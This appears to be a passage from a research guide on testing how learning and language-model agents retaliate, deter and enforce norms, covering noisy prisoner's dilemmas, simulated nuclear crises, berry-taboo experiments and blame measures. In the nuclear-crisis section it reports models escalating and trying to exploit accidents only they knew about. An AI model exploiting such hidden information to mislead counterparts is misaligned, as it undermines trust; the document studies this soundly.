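Retaliation doesn't always escalate outside such force-matching tasks either. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* (McCurry, Donaldson and May, 2025) describes a game in which two people who know each other compete face to face for 30 rounds, and the winner of each round sends the loser a blast of noise at a level from 1 to 8. *Both partners' negative emotion drives aggression during couples' conflict* reports that couples who exchanged noise blasts tended to match each other, with a correlation of 0.44 between the level of each blast and the next. The researchers expected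 the blasts to get louder over time but found no sign of this.

Some of that correlation could come from differences between couples, since partners who were both loud throughout would have matching levels without retaliating. But the researchers also saw partners matching each other from round to round within couples. A flat trend doesn't rule out short flare-ups, because levels that rise and then fall can average out. McCurry and colleagues fitted a model of two linked oscillators, which can capture such cycles. An evaluator should plot individual exchanges before concluding that an agent never escalates.

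### How one mistake echoes

Noise causes particular trouble when both agents retaliate. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, and A defects by mistake in round 1 while B cooperates. In round 2, B retaliates while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 3, A retaliates while B cooperates. They keep alternating until another mistake interrupts them, and each averages 2.5 points per round instead of 3. Both reply ratios are exactly 1, so the retaliation doesn't die out on its own.

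Another mistake can return both players to cooperation, but it can also lead both to defect. In a long enough game with random mistakes, two tit-for-tat players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four combinations of moves. Their average payoff is then (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4, or 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

The usual remedy is to forgive some defections. Suppose the focal agent responds to a defection by cooperating with probability q and retaliating otherwise. A co-player that defects once gains 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round it cooperates, and it loses 3 points if the focal agent retaliates, for an expected loss of 3(1 − q). For a very patient co-player, the defection doesn't pay as long as

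3(1 − q) ≥ 2,

so q can be at most 1/3. Constant defection would give the co-player an average of 5q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 4q per round, which exceeds 3 only when q is above 1/2. The occasional raid is therefore the tighter limit. With a less patient co-player, the loss counts for less and the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ). This is about 0.26 when δ is 0.9, and falls to zero at a δ of 2/3, the point at which even strict tit for tat barely deters.

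If both agents forgive a third of defections, each has an average reply ratio of 2/3, and one mistake leads to an average of three defections, including the mistake. If only the focal agent forgives and the co-player makes the mistake, the average is five.

An evaluator can measure q, the rate at which the focal agent forgives defections, by pairing the agent with Melting Pot's noisy tit-for-tat partner and counting how often it forgives an accidental defection. In a game with these payoffs, an agent that never forgives will get caught in cycles of retaliation, and one that forgives much more than a third of the time invites exploitation.

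### Noise among language-model strategies

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how strategies written by language models cope with mistakes. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds, with the same payoffs as above. They turned the strategies into programs and ran tournaments with and without noise. Noise gave each move a 10% chance of changing to the opposite one. The table shows the average payoff per round when cooperative strategies met each other.

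| How the model received the task | ChatGPT-4o, no noise | ChatGPT-4o, noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no noise | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a game | 3.00 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| As a game, then revised after self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| As a real-world scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 | 2.64 | 2.51 |

At this level of noise, two players who always try to cooperate would average 2.89, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. Claude's first two sets of cooperative strategies therefore did worse with each other than tit for tat would have. They probably answered some accidents with more than one defection. Willis and colleagues noticed that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with the opponent's, which could prolong a punishment after an accident put one side ahead. When Claude began by planning for a situation such as a trade negotiation,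 its strategies handled accidents much better.

These strategies were cooperative by design and did well without noise. A test without mistakes would have missed the problem completely.

Willis and colleagues also simulated populations of 12 agents in which copies of successful agents gradually replaced others. When the populations began with equal numbers of aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents, noise made aggressive agents more likely to take over, for both models and all three prompts. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the simulations with four newer models and found the same in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the plain game prompt, for example, aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs without noise and 24% with it.

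Willis and colleagues suggest that noise helps aggressive agents by masking their aggression, because a victim can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. That may be part of the reason, but their payoffs also support a simpler explanation. Noise leads cooperative agents to punish each other for accidents, which removes much of their advantage over aggressive ones. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the task as a game, cooperative strategies earned 1.57 more than aggressive ones against a cooperative opponent without noise, but only 0.62 more with it. As the advantage shrinks, chance decides more of the runs, and chance alone would let aggressive agents take over in a third of them. An evaluator could separate the two explanations by telling the strategies which moves were accidents. If masking explains why noise helps aggressive agents, they should lose most of that benefit when they can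 no longer pass off attacks as mistakes.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can only cooperate or defect. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gave language models 30 options, from complete surrender through conventional fighting to strategic nuclear war. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Both sides chose their moves at the same time.

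Eight of the options were concessions, and no model chose any of them in 329 turns. The models de-escalated only by reducing the violence, and their mildest move was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for them, or that they expected any concession to ruin their reputation. The scenarios may also have contributed, since leaders in some of them were told that the opportunity might not come again.

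Payne examined what opponents did after 268 nuclear-level moves, which included both threats and weapon use. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of these moves, and after 18% of those at or above tactical nuclear use. He concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred opponents and more often provoked counter-escalation.

This is good evidence that the models seldom backed down, but it doesn't measure deterrence. Payne's 25% has no comparison with a player that never retaliated, so we don't know how often opponents would have stepped down after a milder response. If that rate were 10%, the nuclear moves helped, and if it were 40%, they made things worse. The 268 moves also include unprovoked ones. The numbers on Payne's scale rank the options but don't measure harm, so we can't calculate reply ratios from them.

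GPT-5.2 usually held back in crises without a deadline, and it lost every one of those games against the other two models. Payne argues that its opponents escalated because they trusted it not to respond aggressively. But GPT-5.2 differed from the other models in many ways, including that it tended to underestimate its opponents. A cleaner test would replace its retaliatory moves with milder ones in some runs but not others.

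How far a crisis escalated depended heavily on which models were paired. In a crisis about an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes in a 16-turn game of the same crisis.

The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a model's chosen move with a more aggressive one. Only the affected model knew that its move was an accident, and some models tried to exploit this. GPT-5.2 reasoned after one accident that its opponent might now think it unpredictable. Because the accidents were random, an evaluator could test how models respond to unplanned provocation by comparing what opponents did after an accident with what they did after the same intended move went ahead unchanged.

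### Deterrence that leaves no record

If the threat of retaliation deters every attack, the agent never retaliates, and its record contains no punishments. The record of an agent that would tolerate any attack also contains none, so counting punishments can't distinguish the most effective deterrent from no deterrent.

Koulouris and Campajola counted how often during training an agent's first trade happened to match the profitable deviation, and how often the other agent responded by selling more. Both counts rose, peaked at around episode 18,000 and then fell. The researchers see this as consistent with successful deterrence, in which agents learn to punish deviations and then have fewer to punish. But they also reduced the randomness in the agents' actions during the first 30,000 episodes, so accidental deviations would probably have become rarer anyway. The forced trade is better evidence,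 because it set off the punishment again at the end of training.

An evaluator should likewise force an attack on any agent with a peaceful record. If the agent doesn't retaliate, the peace must have had a cause other than retaliation, such as partners that wouldn't have attacked anyway.

### Punishments that training never moderated

Training does not moderate a punishment that never happens, as the grim trigger described earlier illustrates. Training on other situations may also change how a neural network would respond to an attack, and that change goes uncorrected when no attacks occur.

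Occasional mistakes in training can put pressure on agents to learn how strongly to retaliate. If each player has a 10% chance of error per round, the first accidental defection between two permanent retaliators comes after about five rounds on average. From then on they each average about 1.3 points per round, compared with 2.25 for two tit-for-tat players, so training would favour the milder rule. Koulouris and Campajola's agents encountered deviations during training, which gave them some chance to learn how strongly to respond.

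The evaluator can measure how much of an agent's retaliation is excessive by blocking a random share of its retaliatory acts and raising that share until a co-player gains by attacking. With the payoffs used above and a very patient co-player, tit for tat still deters attacks with up to a third of its retaliation blocked. If an agent would still deter attackers with 80% of its retaliation blocked, most of the harm it does by retaliating is unnecessary for deterrence. The test should include attacks milder and more severe than any in training, because an agent that responds sensibly to a familiar attack may have had no practice with others.

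### A separate verdict for each co-player

An agent can deter one co-player and escalate with another, so the evaluator should judge each pairing separately. In the hypothetical results near the start of this section, the agent deters both partners that reform, adds harm without deterring the one that never reforms, and escalates with the one that hits back harder. The verdict should account for total harm because retaliation can do more harm than it prevents. If a co-player's attacks fall from 10 to 7 but the focal agent adds 7 of its own, total attacks rise by 4. Each row of the table compares the real policy with the version that never retaliates.

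| Co-player's later attacks | Total harm by both sides | Verdict for this co-player |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Lower | Retaliation deters |
| Fewer | Higher | Retaliation deters, but does more harm than it prevents |
| About the same | Higher | Retaliation adds harm without deterring |
| More, or more severe | Higher | Retaliation escalates |
| None with either version | About the same | No verdict until the evaluator forces an attack or trains an attacker |

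## Judging agents that have learned to punish norm violations

Suppose an agent trains in a group that punishes anyone who eats red berries. In a held-out test, the agent sees a stranger eat a red berry and shoots the stranger. Berries are plentiful, so the stranger took nothing that anyone needed, and it had no way of knowing the rule.

By the definitions used so far, the shot is a first strike, because the stranger had harmed nobody. This holds even if the agent would not have fired had the stranger eaten a different berry. But the shot is also a punishment, since it was a response to the stranger's conduct. An evaluator needs both descriptions, because "first strike" alone doesn't distinguish this agent from one that shoots peaceful neighbours for their apples, and "punishment" alone doesn't show that the stranger was harmless.

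### Training agents to enforce a food taboo

The case is close to a real experiment in which Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents in a world with forbidden berries. They described it in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) and more fully in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

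Eight agents at a time, drawn from a population of 12, spend 1,000 steps gathering berries of 24 colours. One colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a berry of that colour, an agent starts earning one point per berry instead of four. The delay makes it very hard for a learning agent to work out which berry caused the loss.

Some berries are taboo. An agent that eats one appears in a different colour to the other agents but not to itself. Köster and colleagues call such an agent "marked". Any agent can fire a punishing beam at any other, and a hit removes the mark.

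| Event | Points for the agent that acts | Points for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Eats a berry | +4 | none |
| Eats a berry while poisoned | +1 | none |
| Hits an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |
| Hits a marked agent | +15 | −35 |

Each population trained under one of three sets of rules. The first made no berry taboo, the second made only the poisonous berry taboo, and the third also made one harmless berry taboo. The researchers call the ban on the harmless berry a "silly rule".

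The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and they learned in stages. They first stopped losing reward by shooting unmarked agents. They then got better at hitting marked ones, and finally learned to leave the taboo berries alone. Punishment helped because it came soon after an agent ate the berry, while the poison took 100 steps to act.

The harmless taboo sped this up. Agents had more offenders to practise on, so they learned to punish well sooner, which gave the others a stronger reason to comply. Later in training, agents with two forbidden berries ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one. Total reward, after subtracting the reward lost to punishment, was also higher with the harmless taboo, but only in the middle of training. The difference was significant in three of ten time periods, and in two of them after correcting for the ten tests.

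There is fairly good evidence that practice was the cause. Among the 15 populations with one taboo, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. In the 2020 preprint, the benefit of the silly rule also tended to be larger when more agents shared the world or the poison was harder to identify, though it did not increase steadily with either.

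The preprint reports that some populations with a single taboo learned to spare unmarked agents but later relapsed into shooting them, while populations with two taboos did not relapse. An evaluator who tests for first strikes at only one point in training could therefore catch the agent during a relapse or miss one, and should test copies saved at several points.

### What the enforcers would do to a stranger

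These agents learned to fire at a colour, so they will probably shoot a stranger if the test environment marks it. Köster and colleagues froze their agents, put each one in an otherwise empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps, and found that the agents still shot a marked player. If the test environment has no marks, a stranger might eat the taboo berry in full view without being shot. The evaluator should say whether the test environment had marks.

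The single-object tests included a marked player and several kinds of berry, but no unmarked player. Agents trained with the silly rule shot the marked player sooner, but this could partly reflect a greater readiness to shoot anyone. Shots at unmarked agents became rare during training, which is some evidence against this. But those agents were familiar, and a neural network might mistake a stranger in an unfamiliar colour for a marked one. Köster and colleagues did not pair their agents with outsiders or move them to a group with other taboos, so the experiments show that agents can learn to enforce an arbitrary rule, but not whom they would enforce it on.

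The enforcers also earned 15 points for hitting a marked agent, nearly as much as four berries, and those points came out of the target's loss. The researchers note that they supplied this reward themselves. An agent that maximises only its own points would learn the same behaviour.

Other agents have to learn for themselves what their group forbids. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) gave each agent a public record of every chance an agent had to punish another, whether it did so, and what it had seen beforehand. Each agent learned from this record to predict what the group would disapprove of, and a built-in motive led it to punish accordingly. The researchers suggest that self-driving cars could use such records to adapt to the driving customs of different cities.

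Freezing an agent that has learned to punish norm violations also freezes what it treats as forbidden. In a held-out test it would go on enforcing its old group's rules, even if it would have learned the new group's rules with learning switched on. If it joins a group of red-berry eaters and starts shooting them, it is a newcomer breaking local rules. A second series of tests with learning on is therefore worth running. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that newcomers to a population will adopt its norms, which implies that a focal agent moved to a new group will adopt that group's norms.

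Language-model agents may apply norms to strangers based on their group labels. Chen found that agents favoured their own group only after seeing the group favour itself, and then applied the pattern to strangers with the same labels. In models that could keep track of individuals, a stranger's own record overrode the label. An evaluator can hide the labels in some episodes to test whether agents punish strangers for their actions or for their group label.

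### Crossing harm with norm-breaking

To tell a retaliator from a norm enforcer, the evaluator independently varies whether the stranger harms the focal agent and whether it breaks the training group's norm. The berry game suits this well because shooting someone never causes a mark, so a stranger can do harm, break the taboo, do both, or do neither. In the harmless conditions, the stranger should make the same approach but fire at empty ground, as a sham.

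Two further conditions help, one in which the stranger has had a chance to learn the rule before it chooses a berry and one in which it shoots a third party instead of the focal agent.

| What the stranger does | Retaliator | Norm enforcer | Indiscriminate attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats an ordinary berry | Holds fire | Holds fire | Attacks |
| Eats the taboo berry | Holds fire | Attacks | Attacks |
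| Eats an ordinary berry and shoots the focal agent | Attacks | Holds fire | Attacks |
| Eats the taboo berry and shoots the focal agent | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Learns the rule and complies | Holds fire | Holds fire | Attacks |
| Learns the rule and breaks it anyway | Holds fire | Attacks | Attacks |
| Shoots a third party | Holds fire | Attacks only if its group punished such attacks | Attacks |

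Real agents will mix enforcement with retaliation. Suppose the focal agent attacks in 2% of episodes after the stranger eats an ordinary berry, 70% after it eats the taboo berry, 12% after it eats an ordinary berry and shoots the focal agent, and 76% after it eats the taboo berry and shoots. Breaking the taboo adds 68 percentage points when the stranger doesn't shoot and 64 when it does, for an average of 66. Being shot adds 10 points after an ordinary berry and 6 after the taboo berry, for an average of 8. This agent mainly enforces the taboo and barely retaliates. If the two averages were reversed, a developer worried about attacks on harmless strangers would have much less to fix.

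The learning condition shows whether the enforcer is more lenient with strangers who don't know the rule. Köster and colleagues' agents probably wouldn't be, since a mark looks the same on a stranger who knew the rule and on one who didn't. To tell them apart, an agent needs evidence of what the stranger knows, such as having seen it watch an earlier punishment. The evaluator can put this evidence in a language-model agent's prompt. Offering the enforcer a harmless warning signal is also useful, because an agent that punishes to get compliance has a reason to warn an ignorant stranger first, while one that punishes for the 15 points has a reason to shoot without warning.

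Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built newcomers that assume the residents share some set of rules and infer those rules from what the residents do and avoid. A similar inference gives a rough estimate of how much a stranger to the berry game must see before it could know that red is taboo. Suppose the residents would eat all 24 colours equally often if no colour were forbidden, and would eat the other 23 equally often if red were forbidden. Each non-red berry that the stranger sees someone eat then raises the odds of a red taboo by a factor of 24/23, so the odds become ten times higher after about 54 such berries. A stranger who arrived five steps ago does not have that evidence.

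Watching a punishment is a much quicker way to learn a norm than watching others comply. *NormGym* (2026) points out that compliant behaviour narrows down the possible norms, whereas sanctions are direct evidence of what the group forbids. In its test, a newcomer to a café, a shop or another everyday setting has to work out a hidden norm while doing its own task. The norm is one of 50, about matters such as where to stand and who goes first. An evaluator could borrow these settings and make the agent under test a resident who decides what to do about the newcomer's mistakes.

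In the third-party condition, the focal agent may attack a stranger that has shot a bystander because it expects to be shot next, rather than to punish a norm violation. Disarming the stranger in plain view immediately after its shot removes that motive, leaving punishment as the explanation for an attack.

### Standing and contrition

*The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare* (1986), by the economist Robert Sugden, sets out a well-known way to decide who is at fault when people who accept the same norms harm each other. Everyone begins in good standing. A player loses good standing by harming someone who has it, but not by harming someone in bad standing, because that harm is a justified punishment. An offender regains good standing by cooperating again, even while the victim is still punishing them.

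A strategy called contrite tit for tat applies this to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not. Suppose A and B both use it, and A defects by mistake in round 1. In round 2, B defects in return and keeps its good standing, while A cooperates and regains its own. In round 3, both cooperate. Under ordinary tit for tat, they would have kept taking turns defecting.

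Köster and colleagues' marks work somewhat like bad standing, since others can earn points by punishing a marked agent and one punishment clears the mark. But an agent that shoots an unmarked neighbour doesn't become marked. It loses 20 points, and other agents have no reason to punish it. The researchers suggest that this penalty could stand in for the disapproval that wrongful punishers would meet in a fuller model.

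Standing depends on agreement about what counts as an offence, and strangers may not agree. Suppose residents forbid red berries, a stranger's group has no food rules, and both groups forbid unprovoked attacks. The table shows four moves.

| Move | By the residents' norms | By the stranger's norms | Coded by harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stranger eats a red berry | Stranger loses standing | No offence | No provocation |
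| 2. Resident shoots stranger | Justified | Resident loses standing | First strike |
| 3. Stranger shoots resident | Stranger offends again | Justified | Retaliation |
| 4. Resident shoots stranger | Justified | Resident offends again | Retaliation |

The two groups agree on what happened but disagree on whether each action was justified. Contrition can't end the fight, because each side is in good standing by its own norms and so has nothing to be contrite about. Two contrite players would trade shots just as two players with reply ratios of 1 would. If the stranger had accepted the residents' rule, it would not have retaliated for the shot at move 2, and the total harm would have been one hit instead of three.

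Coding by harm picks out move 2 as the first injury because it ignores food rules. It therefore agrees with the stranger's group here, and an evaluator should say so. The evaluator can also swap the roles by having a co-player shoot the focal agent for breaking a rule that the focal agent has had time to learn. An agent with a sense of standing should accept the hit without shooting back. An agent that enforces its own group's rules but always shoots back when others enforce theirs will start long fights wherever it goes.

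### Scoring just and unjust punishment

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) built a judgment about fault into the scoring of their simulation in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. Five learning agents play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. After each round, agents can punish their own partner, someone from another pair, or both, depending on the version. The scoring counts punishing a defector as just and punishing a cooperator as unjust.

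| Act | Change in reputation | Change in the agent's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | +1 | set by the game |
| Defects | −1 | set by the game |
| Punishes a defector | +2 | −3 in one version, +2 in another |
| Punishes a cooperator | −3 | −10 |

When punishers lost 3 points overall for justified punishment, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even though punishers gained reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. When punishers gained 2 points instead, every version converged on cooperation. The target lost 3 points in both cases. As in the berry game, enforcement appeared once punishers gained points from it.

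Early in training, agents that could punish only their own partners mostly punished cooperators. From about episode 140 of 2,000 they shifted to punishing defectors, and by the end they hardly punished anyone else. Agents that punished third parties did better at first but never completely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi think that cooperation spread so fast in these populations that the agents had too few defectors to learn from. That fits Köster and colleagues' finding about practice, and it suggests that agents trained in peaceful groups may be the least accurate punishers.

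Dasgupta and Musolesi's scoring is cruder than Sugden's standing rule. An agent that defects against a persistent defector loses one point of reputation, and anyone who punishes it for this gains two, though under Sugden's rule it did nothing wrong. Dasgupta and Musolesi describe the same flaw in an older scheme called image scoring, which gives people no reason to defend themselves. Their scheme also doesn't account for why an agent punished. A cooperator that has just punished someone unjustly still counts as a cooperator, so an agent that punishes it in return loses three points. In tests with strangers, where wrongful punishment is the main worry, the score has to cover punishments as well as moves in the game.

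### Punishing cooperators and punishing punishers

People punish cooperators too. Fehr and Gächter found in public goods games that people will pay to punish free riders and that contributions rise when they can. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran such games with 16 groups around the world for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). Participants in some places punished almost only low contributors, but in others they punished high contributors about as much as low ones. In some groups, this cancelled the benefit of punishment for cooperation.

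Punishment can also provoke retaliation. In *Punishment and Counter-Punishment in Public Good Games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let people punish those who had punished them. About a quarter of punishments led to counter-punishment, cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. A test in which the stranger can't shoot back will therefore underestimate the losses from enforcement.

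Language models show some of the same behaviour. In Teo's public goods game, some sizes of Qwen 2.5 punished high contributors more than low ones, while the 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors more. Making punishment available lowered contributions in the final round by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, whereas it raised them by about 12 in the human study used for comparison. There was little sign of counter-punishment, since the correlation between punishment received in one round and dealt in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. But a correlation near zero could also come from a mixture of agents that retaliate and agents that back down.

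*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a similar fall in contributions across 11 models. The more a model spent on punishment, the further its contributions tended to fall (rank correlation −0.84). Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. This is decent evidence that punishment caused the fall, but it doesn't show whether the models punished free riders or contributors.

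*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) reports an extreme case. Groups of GPT-4 agents could cheat, discuss what had happened and punish one another, and the researchers prompted some groups to be very bold and vengeful. In two of the ten runs with these groups, almost everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were themselves punished because the others judged that they had disrupted order. In another run, a cheater punished an honest agent for attacking a fellow cheater. These punishments were antisocial under the norm against cheating but ordinary enforcement under the norm that the group actually enforced, so an evaluator who automatically labels punishments as just or unjust has to choose which norm to apply.

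### Who is to blame?

People who agree on all the facts of the red-berry case can still blame different parties, because they disagree about what blame requires.

An agent can cause harm without being to blame for it. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) gives the example of a train driver whose train hits a car that has crossed the line illegally. The driver is among the causes of the resulting death but is not responsible for it. Causation alone also doesn't settle who is to blame for the stranger's loss of 35 points. The focal agent fired the shot, but the stranger helped to cause it, since the stranger would have been safe with another berry. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (2023) treats causing an outcome as the weakest of three kinds of responsibility. The next requires that the agent acted knowingly, and the strongest that it also acted intentionally.

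On a second view, set out in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018), an agent is to blame for an outcome only if it also knew how to prevent it. The stranger could have prevented the shot by eating a blue berry, but it didn't know that, so it is not to blame. The focal agent could have prevented the shot simply by not firing.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner turned this idea into a number, which Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, restate and extend. For the focal agent it is

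blame = [P(stranger hit | fire) − P(stranger hit | hold fire)] × (N − c)/N.

P is a probability according to the agent's beliefs, and c is what the agent gives up by not firing, here 15 points. N sets how much such costs count as an excuse. If the two agents are alone, firing raises the probability from 0 to 1, so the blame is 0.85 with N at 100 and 0.25 with N at 20. The formula does not determine which value of N is right.

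The stranger's blame for getting shot depends even more on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. The stranger believes red berries are no more dangerous than blue ones, so by its own beliefs its blame is zero. By the residents' beliefs, eating red might raise the chance of a shot from 0 to 0.9, and since blue berries are just as good, its blame is 0.9. Friedenberg and Halpern allow either, because we sometimes judge people by what they ought to have believed, as with a drunk driver who thought it was safe to drive. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) criticizes formal accounts for leaving out what agents should be expected to know. Friedenberg and Halpern's definition can take these expectations into account but includes no rule for setting them. A test could set them using the earlier calculation about watching berries, so that the stranger is expected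 to know the norm against eating red berries if it has seen enough.

Another problem is that if seven residents are all ready to shoot, the formula gives each almost no blame, because the others would have hit the stranger anyway. Friedenberg and Halpern discuss the same difficulty with 100 fishermen who together empty a lake. They first work out how much the group could have reduced the harm by coordinating, and at what cost. They then divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each member adds to every possible subgroup. Seven interchangeable residents with a group blame of 0.7 would get 0.1 each. If they had no means of agreeing to spare newcomers, the group's blame would be low, and so would each resident's.

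Some dispute that blame can be divided this way. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared a group's responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which no single ingredient supplies in a fixed amount. Beckers finds it unacceptable that nobody in a ten-person firing squad should be responsible, and argues that an agent is responsible if it could have made itself less likely to be the cause without making the outcome more likely. By that test, each resident who hits the stranger is responsible, whatever the other six would have done. His test seems better for judging a single trained agent, because the evaluator wants to know about that agent's conduct and can change only that agent.

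Neither approach accounts for whether the norm deserved enforcing. Yet many people would judge the shot by the rule behind it, accepting punishment for breaking a ban on poison but not for breaking a ban on a harmless berry. Friedenberg and Halpern leave legal norms to later work. They also limit each agent to one action, so their formula can't yet handle a four-move exchange.

A norm's existence does not prove its worth. *A Theory of Appropriateness* defines normative behaviour by the pattern of sanctions that supports it, regardless of its merit. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, note that sanctions can stabilise behaviour whether or not it helps anyone. For example, a norm that pushes farmers to become soldiers may save a group with hostile neighbours but impoverish a group without them.

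But merit is hard to assess, even for rules about berries. The silly rule raised total reward in the middle of training by giving agents practice. Frozen agents can't benefit from practice, so this doesn't justify the rule in a held-out test. The poison taboo is easier to defend, because an agent that learns from the punishment benefits from it. A poisoned agent loses 3 points on every berry, so a 35-point punishment leaves it better off if it prevents the agent from eating 12 berries while poisoned. The punishment can't undo the poison the agent has already eaten, though. If the stranger can't learn or is only passing through, it only loses from being shot, under either rule.

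### Reporting cause, function and justification separately

Since these questions have different answers, a report should give three findings instead of a single label such as "aggressive" or "norm-abiding".

| Finding | How to get it | Example for the red-berry case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause: what sets off the attack | Cross harm with norm-breaking | Breaking the taboo adds 66 percentage points, being shot adds 8 |
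| Function: what the attack achieves for the agent or its group | Remove the payment, the audience or the chance of changing the offender | Attacks fade when they stop earning 15 points |
| Justification: whether the attack was warranted | State the norm, what the stranger could have known and the harm done | Warranted by the residents' norm, unwarranted by the stranger's, and the stranger could not have known |

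The experiment shows the first finding directly, and that finding should not depend on anyone's moral views. The second usually requires further training or conditions. A frozen policy will keep firing at marked agents whether or not it is rewarded, so the evaluator has to resume training on a copy, remove the reward and see whether the attacks decline.

With language models, the evaluator can check what purpose punishment serves by making the decision private, as in the earlier tests of costly punishment. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) reports a 16% drop in punishment by simulated agents when nobody would learn of it. The researchers attribute the drop to concern for reputation and the remaining punishment to an intrinsic wish to enforce fairness. The second conclusion is less secure because agents without individual personas punished every time,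 which may reflect a habit of the model rather than a wish for fairness.

The third finding is a judgment, so the report should state the premises behind it to let a reader who rejects one reach a different verdict. It should also include the harm figures here. In the berry game, the group loses 20 points for each punishment of an offender and 55 for each punishment of an innocent, so an evaluator can block the agent's shots in half the episodes and see whether the strangers and residents together end up better or worse off without them.

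## Analysing the results and reporting a verdict

### Why ordinary logs are misleading

Logs of ordinary play can make an aggressive agent look retaliatory, because its own behaviour helps cause the attacks it receives. The simplest measure of retaliation is how often an agent attacks just after its co-player has attacked. An agent that provokes its neighbours draws many attacks, and if it then carries on as before, this measure counts its next attacks as retaliation.

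*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 24 games for language-model agents. In its ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the retaliation rate is the probability that an agent defects in the round right after its opponent does. The rate makes up a sixth of the agent's behavioural score for this game, and a higher rate raises the score. Xie and colleagues call the rate useful for telling punitive behaviour from exploitative behaviour, but an agent that always defects gets full marks on it, as on the similar measures described earlier. That agent also gets full marks on a second indicator, which rewards agents for not switching between moves.

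Comparing the agent's behaviour after defection and after cooperation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent ignores its opponent completely and repeats its own last move 90% of the time. The opponent plays tit for tat, so after the opening rounds its last move is always a copy of the agent's move two rounds ago. If the opponent has just defected, the agent defected two rounds ago, and it will defect now if it has since switched moves twice or not at all. The probability is

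0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

After the opponent cooperates, the same reasoning gives a 0.18 probability of defection. The agent's retaliation rate would be 82%. M3-Bench also measures reciprocity as the agent's cooperation rate after cooperation minus its cooperation rate after defection. This agent would score 0.64, even though the true effect of the opponent's move is zero.

Randomly timed attacks reveal whether an agent is striking first or retaliating. The evaluator tosses a coin to decide whether the co-player defects in a given round. The agent then defects half the time after both forced defection and forced cooperation, because the coin toss doesn't depend on the agent's earlier moves.

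*SODE* (2026) partly corrects for the agent's own conduct. It looks only at rounds after the agent cooperated, and compares the agent's next move after mutual cooperation with its next move after the opponent exploited it. For the agent above, the difference is correctly zero. But suppose another agent defects 80% of the time in half of its episodes and 20% in the rest, again ignoring its opponent. Against tit for tat, it cooperates 76% of the time after mutual cooperation and 50% after exploitation, because the opponent's defection makes it more likely that the episode is one of the agent's hostile ones. The measure would be 0.26, although the true effect is again zero.

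When players know which round is the last, planned defection can also look like retaliation. Both players in M3-Bench's prisoner's dilemma know that it lasts ten rounds, and Xie and colleagues report a game in which Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the last. If both players plan to defect near the end and one starts a round early, the other will seem to be retaliating. Comparing how a player responds to a forced defection and to forced cooperation in the same round prevents this error.

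Evaluators who can't rerun a test may still be able to use logs of games against opponents that played at random. These opponents' moves don't depend on the agent's, so the logs avoid the bias. M3-Bench includes one such opponent, and Ong and colleagues' tests also include random players. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) used random opponents too, and reported the same measures for an agent that itself played at random, which gives readers a baseline.

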